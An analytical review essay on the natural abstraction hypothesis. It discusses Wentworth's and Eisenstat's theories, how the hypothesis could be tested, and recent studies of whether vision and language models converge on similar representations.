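Another objection is that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but light, which contains no molecules, can also have a temperature. However, this may count in the hypothesis's favour, since temperature is useful partly because things as different as gas and light can share it. The air, the walls and the radiation inside a hot oven all settle at the same temperature, and an observer could measure it from any of them.

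### Senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when two systems share concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept "blue", even if it is otherwise identical to one with a colour camera. Someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of laptops.

The essay's most detailed example is a game played on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square under it. The player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program could treat every square separately, which would take 72 rules, one for each combination of square and colour. It would need only four rules if it used the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Training that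 penalises long programs should therefore produce these concepts, while training without the penalty might not.

Suppose a second system scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. It will probably learn "rim" and "middle" instead, even if it has the same senses and the same limit on program length. The essay suggests that the hypothesis may be true only of systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. This would bring it close to the essay's "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that systems share concepts if they are identical in every respect.

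The game shows that goals can give rise to concepts, but it is an odd test of whether the world can too. The board starts in a random configuration. If each square's colour is independent of the others, you can't learn anything about the rest by looking at one, so there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise and concepts can only come from goals. A forest is different, because you can learn a lot about other trees by looking at one, whatever your goals. A commenter also points out that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. An AI that has to predict people would similarly need human concepts.

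Replying to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth agreed that systems need to interact with mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions. But he said that they don't need the same senses, although systems with very different senses would have to be more capable before they converged. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their science and technology improved. Wentworth also denied that systems need similar goals or constraints. He said that one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals don't converge.

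The hypothesis applies only to systems that have fairly general abilities and goals that reward such abilities. Wentworth compares this to a game in which players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, they have reason to gather resources and learn things that would help with many possible aims. A system could still avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in fine detail, but this might take exponentially more computing power. He expects efficient, correct reasoning to use natural abstractions.

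This leaves a narrower claim than "many kinds of mind learn the same summaries", since bees and spiders may learn only a few of them. The claim still covers general-purpose minds with very strange goals, so it is far from trivial. But it is harder to test, because whenever two systems fail to share a concept, a defender can say that one of them isn't capable enough. The essay describes a suggestion that would help, measuring how quickly concepts diverge as goals diverge. The results would support the hypothesis if only extremely different goals led to very different concepts.

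A more cautious defence is that people and AI systems on Earth have much in common. Cameras record roughly the light that people can see, and people mostly photograph and write about things of human size. Systems trained on this material also have to predict many of the things that people predict. These similarities are a good reason to expect shared concepts, but relying on them gives up most of the claim that the world itself makes some concepts natural. A system trained only on protein structures or particle collisions might have very different concepts, and this defence gives no reason to expect otherwise.

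### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is another attempt to explain when minds will agree on concepts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk. Visitors can ask one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches.

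Ordinary compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, even if the result is unreadable. Condensation organises the information so that someone can answer a few questions without retrieving all of it. *Condensation and relevance* (2026), also by Demski, calls this "local relevance".

Suppose a restaurant tosses a coin to choose between Italian and Japanese food, then serves three courses. For each course, it tosses another coin to choose between two dishes from that cuisine, and no dish appears on both menus. The questions are "What was the first course?" and the same for the second and third. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three ways of organising the notebooks.

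| Courses the visitor asks about | A full notebook for each course | Everything in one notebook | A shared notebook for the cuisine, plus one for each course |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Three | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The last arrangement can't be improved, because it never requires more than the information in the answers. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. The cuisine gets its own notebook because all three answers depend on it. The cuisine is also a natural latent, since any dish reveals it and the choices of dish are otherwise independent.

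Now suppose another coin toss makes the second and third courses either both spicy or both mild. There is no longer an exact natural latent for all three courses. It would have to include the spiciness to explain the connection between the last two, but you can't infer it from the first course. Condensation handles this by adding a notebook tagged only with the second and third courses.

Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same information perfectly, then for any set of questions, the notebooks one person has tagged with all of them determine the notebooks the other has tagged with all of them. The individual notebooks don't have to match. Instead of "spicy" or "mild", someone could record whether the meal was "Italian and mild or Japanese and spicy" or one of the other two combinations. Either record takes one bit, and a clerk who also has the cuisine notebook can work out the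 spiciness from the second. Condensation therefore separates the cuisine from facts that concern only two courses, but the notebooks for those facts can still mix in the cuisine.

The theorem also has an approximate version. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives an example with a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two dice rolls. If each die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the dice's biases form a good condensation. Eisenstat expects concepts to match one to one when they are relevant to sufficiently different sets of observations. Otherwise, one of Alice's concepts might correspond to a small group of Bob's.

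Ordinary objects may not be separate enough for the one-to-one result. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might describe the tree's overall shape and another the details of a branch. If the branch is large, it may be hard to work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch, so the two concepts are difficult to separate. Eisenstat would like to find more examples that are less artificial than the dice.

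Some information can't be arranged in a way that is best, or even approximately best, for every set of questions. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third coin is placed heads up if the results match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, so recording two together saves no space and means reading more to learn about one. But recording all three separately takes three bits, when two bits would be enough because any two coins determine the third.

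In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents, Alice's latent variable must be natural, but Bob can use any variable that explains the connection between the two parts. Eisenstat's theorem on condensation requires both people to organise their information well, but it lets them agree on a whole system of concepts, some relevant to many questions and others to only a few. Demski notes that condensation also ignores how much computation is needed. The clerk can take a million years to decode a notebook without affecting its score, so the problem of the one-way permutation remains.

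The choice of variables still matters. If visitors ask for the positions of the two particles, the side they are on belongs in a shared notebook, but if they ask for the centre of mass and the separation, it belongs only with the centre of mass. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, and is more interested in what minds have in common than in a universally correct way to represent the world. But for a fixed list of questions, perfect condensation still gives essentially one correct way to organise the knowledge, so the observer's influence comes from the choice of questions. A botanist and a program that prices timber could each organise their knowledge of a forest perfectly and still have different concepts, because they have different questions to answer.

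## What does it predict for language models, and what would count against it?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. People wrote most of that text, so they chose its topics, its categories and, in effect, the questions the model learns to answer. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that such a model will contain human-like concepts, but nearly every rival view predicts the same thing, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

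### Learning from human text

To predict the next word of a ghost story, a language model has to learn that ghosts haunt houses, pass through walls and used to be alive. It will form a good concept of a ghost, although there are no ghosts. It will also learn the concept "weed", because gardeners write about weeds. Its concept of a tree may have come from the text in the same way. Researchers who find that concept inside the model can conclude that it has learned how people write about trees, but not that a mind with no access to human writing would divide up a forest the same way.

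A made-up example shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose someone thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely to be true. They are 95% sure that a language model will have a concept of trees if the hypothesis is true, and still 90% sure if it is false, because the model learned from human text. Finding the concept should raise their confidence in the hypothesis only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Now suppose a robot has learned only from its own sensors, and they think it is 70% likely to have the concept if the hypothesis is true and 20% likely if it is false. Finding the concept in the robot would raise their confidence from 50% to about 78%.

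Training on human text is still a good reason to expect language models to have human concepts. *AI alignment*, a short proposal for research on natural abstractions in these models, makes this point and calls for experiments on how the match between human and model concepts changes as models get larger. If the concepts come from the world, the robot should have them too, but if they come from the text, they might fade once developers train AI systems mostly on something other than human text.

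A language model could get human concepts from the structure of the world or from human writing, and the two sources are hard to separate because people write about the world they live in. If "tree" is a natural abstraction, human writing passes it on to the model and only makes it easier to learn. Training on human text therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis, but it makes finding human concepts in a model much weaker evidence for it.

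Wentworth prefers to study networks that generate images, partly because they have to start from pixels. He describes text, in the 2024 edition of *The Plan*, as already a high-level representation, far removed from the physical world. A researcher who finds a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model learns little about physical humans and dogs until someone works out how the words relate to the animals.

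Some commenters disagreed. One expected text and images to reflect the structure of the world equally well for most research purposes. Another argued that text is cleaner than images and much closer to concepts that people understand. That may make language models easier to study, but it is a drawback in a test of this hypothesis, because people wrote the text using their own concepts.

### Four explanations for similar concepts

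Two AI systems could have similar concepts for more than one reason. The hypothesis requires the similarity to come from the structure of the world. For example, trees may resemble each other so much that any good learner will notice.

Shared human data could have the same effect, even without text. People photograph things that interest them and usually put them near the middle of the picture. If they also label the pictures "dog" or "chair", the labels supply human categories directly.

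Networks may also agree because they are built alike. Most large language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and developers train nearly all neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce the error. If this process favours certain solutions, such as simple ones, two networks could agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. Shared design is a less convincing explanation when a network agrees with people, whose brains learn differently.

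The similarity could also be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Suppose they show 1,000 pictures to two networks and try to predict the activity of one unit in network B from a weighted sum of 4,000 units in network A. They have 4,000 weights to choose and only 1,000 values to match, so they can almost always find a perfect fit, even if the unit in B produces random noise. To rule this out, they would have to test the same weights on new pictures.

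The table shows which observations each explanation predicts. "Data held apart" means that the systems learn from separate sources that share as little human influence as possible.

| Observation | Structure of the world | Shared human data | Shared architecture | Artefact of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar concepts in models trained on text | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the models are built alike | Possible |
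| Similar concepts in systems trained without text | Yes | Only if people selected or labelled the data | Yes, if the systems are built alike | Possible |
| Similar concepts across different architectures and training objectives | Yes | Yes, if they share data | No, unless the designs have hidden similarities | Possible |
| Similarity that rises with capability, with data held apart | Yes | No | Only if larger systems share stronger biases | Only if the score rises with size |
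| Similarity between untrained networks | Not from learning | No | Yes | Yes |

Each row could be explained by something other than the structure of the world. Untrained networks are a useful baseline. They have learned nothing, but even with random connections they often respond similarly to two similar pictures. Researchers should therefore count only the similarity that training adds.

The best evidence would combine several rows. For example, one system might learn about a forest from laser scans, while another with a different architecture learns from sounds and chemical sensors. If both developed a variable for individual trees, and the match improved as their predictions improved, shared text and shared design would be poor explanations. Human choices could still have influenced the result, because somebody had to choose the forest and decide where to put the sensors.

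### What would count against each part

Detailed simulations would count against abstractability if they showed that distant events usually depend on a large share of a system's details. A test would need to set in advance how small a summary has to be, because almost any summary is small compared with a full description of a gas with 10^22 molecules. A million numbers would be a tiny fraction of that description, but nobody could use them in everyday thought.

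Human-compatibility would fail if human categories turned out to be poor summaries of what matters at a distance. This is measurable in principle. Let X be the full state of a system, E its distant surroundings, and S a summary of X. The summary can't contain more information about the surroundings than the system does, so the fraction it keeps,

I(S; E) / I(X; E),

lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a system shares ten bits of information with its surroundings. A human category that takes five bits to record might keep two of them, while some unfamiliar five-bit summary keeps four and a half. If this were typical, human concepts would not be the natural ones, even if every AI agreed on what the natural ones were.

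Convergence would be in doubt if two systems made equally good predictions but the concepts of one couldn't be translated into those of the other. The predictions have to be equally good because otherwise one system may just have learned less. Researchers would also have to limit how complicated a translation can be, or even a system that stored only raw data would count as sharing the other's concepts. One reasonable rule would be to allow only weighted sums of a network's activity, and to test them on new examples.

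Evidence that systems trained on separate data become less alike as they become more capable would also count against convergence. Wentworth expects them to become more alike. But AI systems could become more alike while moving away from human concepts, which would count against human-compatibility but not convergence.

How much a failure damages the hypothesis also depends on how strong a version someone holds. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes a "unique" version, which says each phenomenon has one natural theory, from a "useful" version, which says there are several good sets of concepts. The commenter thinks that competing schools of scientists more or less disprove the unique version. That seems too quick, since one school may be wrong, or the two may be studying different aspects of the same thing. But if two schools predicted the same results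 equally well with concepts that didn't translate, the unique version would be false, at least in that field. The commenter accepts the useful version and is still optimistic, because an AI might learn enough sets of concepts to include the human one, but few enough for people to search through. To refute the useful version, researchers would have to show that this search was impractical.

### The test planned in 2021

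The most direct test of the hypothesis, proposed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, wouldn't involve language models. It would calculate which information in a simulated system is relevant to distant parts of it, then compare that information with the concepts people and AI systems use. Because the information is calculated from the simulated physics, the test largely avoids the problem that a model trained on human text may have learned human concepts from the text.

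The calculation proved too hard, which Wentworth illustrates in a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* with small patches of wood in two parts of a chair. To describe how one part depends on the other, he would need a probability for every combination of states the patches could be in. With 100 patches and ten possible states each, there are 10^100 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

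The obvious method also has to average over everything that might happen between the two parts. In general, this problem is #P-complete, like counting every solution to a puzzle instead of finding one. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve all such problems.

Wentworth already had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. He hoped to extend it to more complicated systems by treating them as roughly linear over small regions, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. This approach failed for chaotic systems. He could work out how fast two nearby paths separate within a small region, but a chaotic system's path leaves that region, wanders widely and eventually comes back close to where it started. Which information survives depends on the whole path, so he couldn't determine it from any small region.

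After this, Wentworth went back to theory. The telephone theorem suggested looking for quantities that match from one part of a system to another. This is easier because it means solving equations instead of averaging over every possibility. In September 2021, he felt very close to having a program that could take in a simulation and output its abstractions. But he was relying on his conjecture about exponential families, which he later thought was probably false.

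Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried by the lack of major experiments as of March 2023, since Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical and had developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021, he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. They also doubted that the theory was the best route, because researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on convergence without it. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He added that the unsettled details of his theory made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

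The next serious attempt was an image editor. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months looking for natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If the latents matched human concepts, users could edit a picture by changing them directly. One aim was to move one person's head without changing anything else in the picture.

According to Wentworth, the editor did not work very well, and he and Lorell came to see the project as a major mistake because they learned so little from it. They had deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, so the failure could have come from the shortcuts rather than the theory, and it is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, which is closer to the original plan because the low-level physics is well understood, but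 found nothing notable.

The 2025 edition of *The Plan* proposes training networks with different architectures on different images or videos of physical systems, then checking whether they converge in what they represent and how they represent it. Wentworth calls this side of the work "wide open". Neither yearly update describes a completed version of the test he planned in 2021.

Physicists have developed a method similar to the first step of that test. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017) starts with a system of many interacting parts, such as the atoms in a crystal, and picks out a small block of them. The method ignores a buffer zone around the block and searches for the summary S of the block, limited in size, that has the most mutual information, I(S; E), with the environment E beyond the buffer. A wider buffer filters out more short-range detail.

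This calculation is also difficult when there are many variables, so *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) uses neural networks to estimate the mutual information. To test abstractability this way, researchers would have to keep enlarging the summary and check that it soon stopped gaining information. Testing human-compatibility would be a much bigger step, because a physicist's model of a crystal does not include everyday objects such as chairs or dogs.

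### Do failures to converge count?

Critics complain that defenders of the hypothesis never seem to count anything against it. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, the essay's author says that when told many systems don't share abstractions, people agree that this is obvious and move on to another feature of the hypothesis without treating the point as a problem. A commenter on Chan, Lang and Jenner's review worries that the word "most" in "most cognitive systems" lets a defender treat any failure as an exception. A reviewer of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked what would count as success or failure.

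Honeybees illustrate the problem. A bee that has found nectar dances to tell other bees roughly how far away the nectar is. People don't naturally have a concept of this dance, which looks like a failure to converge. But they can learn the concept from a short description, and the essay predicts that defenders will cite this as evidence for the hypothesis. The essay counters that people needed years of study to understand the dance, and made the effort only because they wanted to understand bees.

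Both observations are fair, but they concern different claims. People's ability to learn the concept supports the claim that general-purpose minds can learn any natural abstraction, but not the claim that they will arrive at the same ones without being shown. The two claims can be tested separately, but a defender who switches to one whenever evidence counts against the other makes the hypothesis impossible to refute.

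Some exceptions are also reasonable, such as the person who has never seen snow. To keep a lack of capability from excusing every other failure, researchers could measure capability in advance by how well each system predicts its environment, rather than by how human its concepts look.

Several defenders have said what would change their minds. Wentworth names a failure of convergence between systems with different goals. He also predicts that weaker systems will use different selections from the same discrete set of abstractions, not a continuous range of blends. Another commenter on the essay would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if researchers compared AI systems' natural latents and found that the systems represented the world differently. This commenter thinks the hypothesis holds under some restricted set of assumptions, and sees it more as a useful way of looking at minds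 than as something to bet one's life on.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, but that the few available tests on humans, some animals and AI systems are consistent with it. This is only mildly encouraging, because there are few distinct kinds of mind to examine, and evidence can be consistent with a hypothesis without testing it strongly.

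Researchers might be able to test Wentworth's prediction about blends by training many small networks to predict different things about a machine, giving each network room to store only one number about a particular gear. It would support the prediction if every network stored either the gear's speed or its temperature, and count against it if the stored number shifted smoothly from one to the other as the task changed. Defenders couldn't explain that second result by saying the networks weren't capable enough.

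But suppose one network has to predict whether the gear will scrape against its casing. Metal expands when it gets hot, and a spinning gear also stretches slightly, so the most useful number would be a blend of temperature and speed. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that this blend is the gear's diameter, which is a natural concept. That might be right, but defenders may be able to give a similar answer for any blend useful enough for a network to learn. To rule out such after-the-fact answers, researchers would need to list the gear's natural abstractions before training the networks. Producing such lists was the purpose of the program that Wentworth thought he had almost finished in 2021.

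## Do AI models converge on the same representations?

Researchers can test convergence by comparing networks, even without a list of natural abstractions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as AI models improve, their representations grow more alike, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They think this happens because all the models are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about that dog are two shadows of the same animal.

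This is close to the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't include human-compatibility.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and checking whether they represent the same ones similarly. For example, if one network represents a beagle and a poodle similarly and a bus very differently, researchers check whether the other network does too. They can't simply compare the networks unit by unit, because the twelfth unit in one has no particular connection with the twelfth unit in the other.

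The neighbour measure lists the k items closest to each item in each network, then gives the average fraction that appear on both lists. The global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores how closely the two networks' similarities between all pairs of items match, from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues relied on the neighbour measure because their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argue that it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

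They first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and dataset. Models that did well on more visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than weaker models did.

They then compared vision models, which saw 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which read only the pictures' captions. Suppose a vision model places ten pictures closest to a picture of a lighthouse. The neighbour measure counts how many of those ten pictures' captions are also among the ten that the language model places closest to the lighthouse's caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with the vision models. Language models that shared more neighbours with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

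The highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten, so the agreement is more than chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

Shared text can't easily explain this result, because most of the vision models weren't trained on text. The exceptions, CLIP models, learned from pictures with captions and matched the language models better. But people took the pictures, so shared human data could still explain the result. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards similar representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

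### Why models might agree

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but far fewer representations will work if it also has to name objects and judge distances. The second is size. If there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to find it, while small ones may settle on different approximations. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

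The pressure from tasks fits the natural abstraction hypothesis best because it should affect any general-purpose mind, whereas a preference for simple solutions may be specific to neural networks. The argument from size assumes that there is a single best representation, which is a large part of the hypothesis itself.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. Under mild conditions, the best such network represents observations a and b by vectors f(a) and f(b) that satisfy

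⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The left-hand side is the inner product of the two vectors, which measures their similarity. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. If dogs and leads turn up together eight times as often as they would by chance, the first term on the right is log 8.

Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share a picture or a description. The pictures of the dog and the lead then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A network trained on pictures therefore learns the same similarities as one trained on text, apart from a constant.

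In this idealised world, the agreement comes entirely from the statistics of events. But real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. A picture can have many captions, and a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues expect the information that pictures and text share to limit how similar the models can become. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions raised the similarity between vision and language models.

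### Larger models can score higher by accident

A similarity score can rise with the size of the models even if they have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons. First, a layer with more units has more ways to match another layer by chance. For unrelated networks, the similarity score CKA grows roughly in line with d/n, where d is the number of units in a layer and n is the number of items. Second, deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, with 900 pairs for two 30-layer networks. Researchers usually report only the best match, and more pairs make a high score by chance more likely.

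To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then find the best score across all layers again. They do this many times and set a threshold τ that the shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time. If s is the real score, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ.

For example, suppose a small model scores 0.50 and its threshold is 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A larger model scores 0.60, but its threshold is 0.55, so its calibrated score is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The larger model has a higher raw score but a lower calibrated score.

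Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, in the same kind of test that Huh and colleagues used, with 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

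If they are right, the rise in global similarity was mostly an artefact of the measure, while the rise in shared neighbours was not. But their comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. As a global measure that ignores exact distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. They found that stronger models generally had more links in common, even after calibration.

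They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about the distance involved. Under a fairly mild version of this rule, a 10% disagreement reduced the credit to about 39%. The average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for links. As the rule became stricter, scores also rose less steeply with model capability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

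The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were links of this kind. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but it wasn't clear that this overlap rose with model size.

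### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. In the example above, the larger model's score of 0.60 comes from its best layer, but its threshold of 0.55 may come from a different layer. If the best layer scores only 0.30 on shuffled captions, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the larger model would be well ahead.

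This can happen because CKA's accidental score is higher for layers whose activity varies in more independent directions, and the layer with the highest accidental score sets the threshold for the whole comparison. The neighbour measure doesn't have this problem because its accidental score is k/(n − 1) for every layer.

To test this, Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means that CKA always rises with size and −1 means that it always falls.

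| Language model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the best score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration left the trend in Pythia almost unchanged but reversed it in LLaMA-1. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last one in each network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

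Their explanation is incomplete. They expected the trend in LLaMA-1 to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best one, but it still reversed, to −0.88. They also had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance.

The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in each network's activity before comparing networks. Shi and colleagues found that, halfway through the BLOOMZ models, both CKA and shared neighbours rose with model size with this step but fell without it, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92. Although the neighbour measure is less sensitive to calibration than CKA, it still depends on other choices. So far, the evidence for rising similarity is too fragile to support a strong claim about the structure of the world.

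### Broad categories and fine detail

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture may have few close matches. The nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be a lorry because the set contains nothing more similar. Two models could then share neighbours simply because both distinguish vehicles from animals.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding more pictures and captions. The overlap between one vision model's ten nearest neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With more items, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models usually found different ones. For example, the vision model might match a picture of a car to another car in the same position, while the language model matched its caption to one about the same make of car. Overlaps were much higher for pairs of vision models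 and pairs of language models, remaining between 0.35 and 0.62.

The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of nearest neighbours compared was always set to 1% of the collection. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased the overlap, but the improvement levelled off at about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions explains only part of the difference.

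Shi and colleagues object that a larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together. At least part of the fall therefore reflects a change of scale. This is a fair point about comparing the scores, but it is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the overlap between vision and language models fell much faster than the overlap between pairs of vision models, and the overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting points hardly fell.

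Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in recent language models, by comparing 55 language models with the same type of vision model. Recent models that scored higher on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched the vision model better, although the trend partly continued for scores on tests of common sense and text prediction. The vision model may have limited how closely they could match, because it stayed fixed while the language models improved. Even so, the result is evidence against a simple rule that similarity keeps rising with capability.

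Agreement on broad categories is still relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because most everyday concepts are broad categories. But Koepke and colleagues point out that training on overlapping internet data would also produce this agreement.

The results on fine detail are also weaker evidence against shared concepts than they may seem. Both models could represent a car's make and its position but weight them differently. They would then have different nearest neighbours for the same input, even though their concepts were the same.

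*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives this idea some support. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Image and text models often matched better when compared by these features than by their original representations.

Bangachev and colleagues propose that all models represent the same attributes of an item, but with different strengths and some noise. A photograph of a beagle might have the attributes "dog", "brown" and "outdoors". Other photographs with those attributes would be nearby in any good model, but the exact distances would depend on how strongly the model represents colour or location. This would explain why models agree more about neighbours than about distances. The proposal is also closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis,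 because it concerns the variables themselves.

They also found that language models and text embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector, agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement seems to grow with 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so models should disagree about ten times as much on a word that is 100 times rarer. This is what one would expect if the models were all estimating the same thing from limited samples. But models trained on similar text also share more examples of common words, so shared human data could explain the result just as well as the structure of the world could.

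### Untrained networks can be more alike

If training makes networks converge, they should be more alike after training than before. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite when they gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models. The average CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for versions with random weights. The average overlap between the models' nearest neighbours was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

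Some of the CKA between untrained networks may be due to chance, since Usama and Chang didn't calibrate it and each layer has more units than there were problems. But chance can't explain the neighbour result, because they used five neighbours, and unrelated networks would have an overlap of only 5/799, or about 0.006.

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less similar. This is strong evidence that a high similarity score between transformers doesn't by itself show that they have learned the same concepts.

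Training could still produce shared concepts. Two untrained networks might both represent a pair of problems as similar because the problems share many words. After training, the networks might agree less overall, but both represent two problems as similar because the problems are about friction. A single score can't distinguish these kinds of agreement, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one wouldn't show how much the networks had learned in common.

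CKA also varied widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. In the trained models, it was close to zero at the first layer, where each model turns pieces of words into vectors, but reached 0.944 in the middle. It then fell sharply after the layer where Usama and Chang could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. They interpret this as a sign that the models process questions in similar ways but produce answers differently.

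They also found that the models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong than on problems most got right, except in mathematics. They see this as a challenge to the Platonic representation hypothesis. However, the hypothesis predicts that better models will be more alike, not that models will be more alike on easier problems.

A smaller comparison gives a different result for neighbours. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), Cárdenas Piepereit compares Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, two language models with different architectures. In their middle layers, CKA fell from about 0.81 before training to less than 0.02 afterwards, but the overlap between neighbours rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30.

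Cárdenas Piepereit thinks that CKA fell because trained networks have a few extremely large activations that dominate the calculation. This may also help explain why cutting off extreme values changed Shi and colleagues' results so much. The increase in shared neighbours is some evidence that training adds similarity of its own, at least when the architectures differ. But it comes from only one pair of models and a few dozen words, so it doesn't overturn Usama and Chang's finding.

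### Translating one model's representations into another's

If two models have the same concepts, a fairly simple translator should be able to turn one model's representations into the other's. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to do this, using matching examples from both models. The networks then translated the first model's representations of 20 new questions. A translation succeeded if it was closest to the second model's representation of the same question. Between models with the same basic design, 45% to 50% of translations succeeded, compared with 5% expected by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, exactly 5% succeeded. This fits the explanation based on shared architecture, although 20 questions is a small test.

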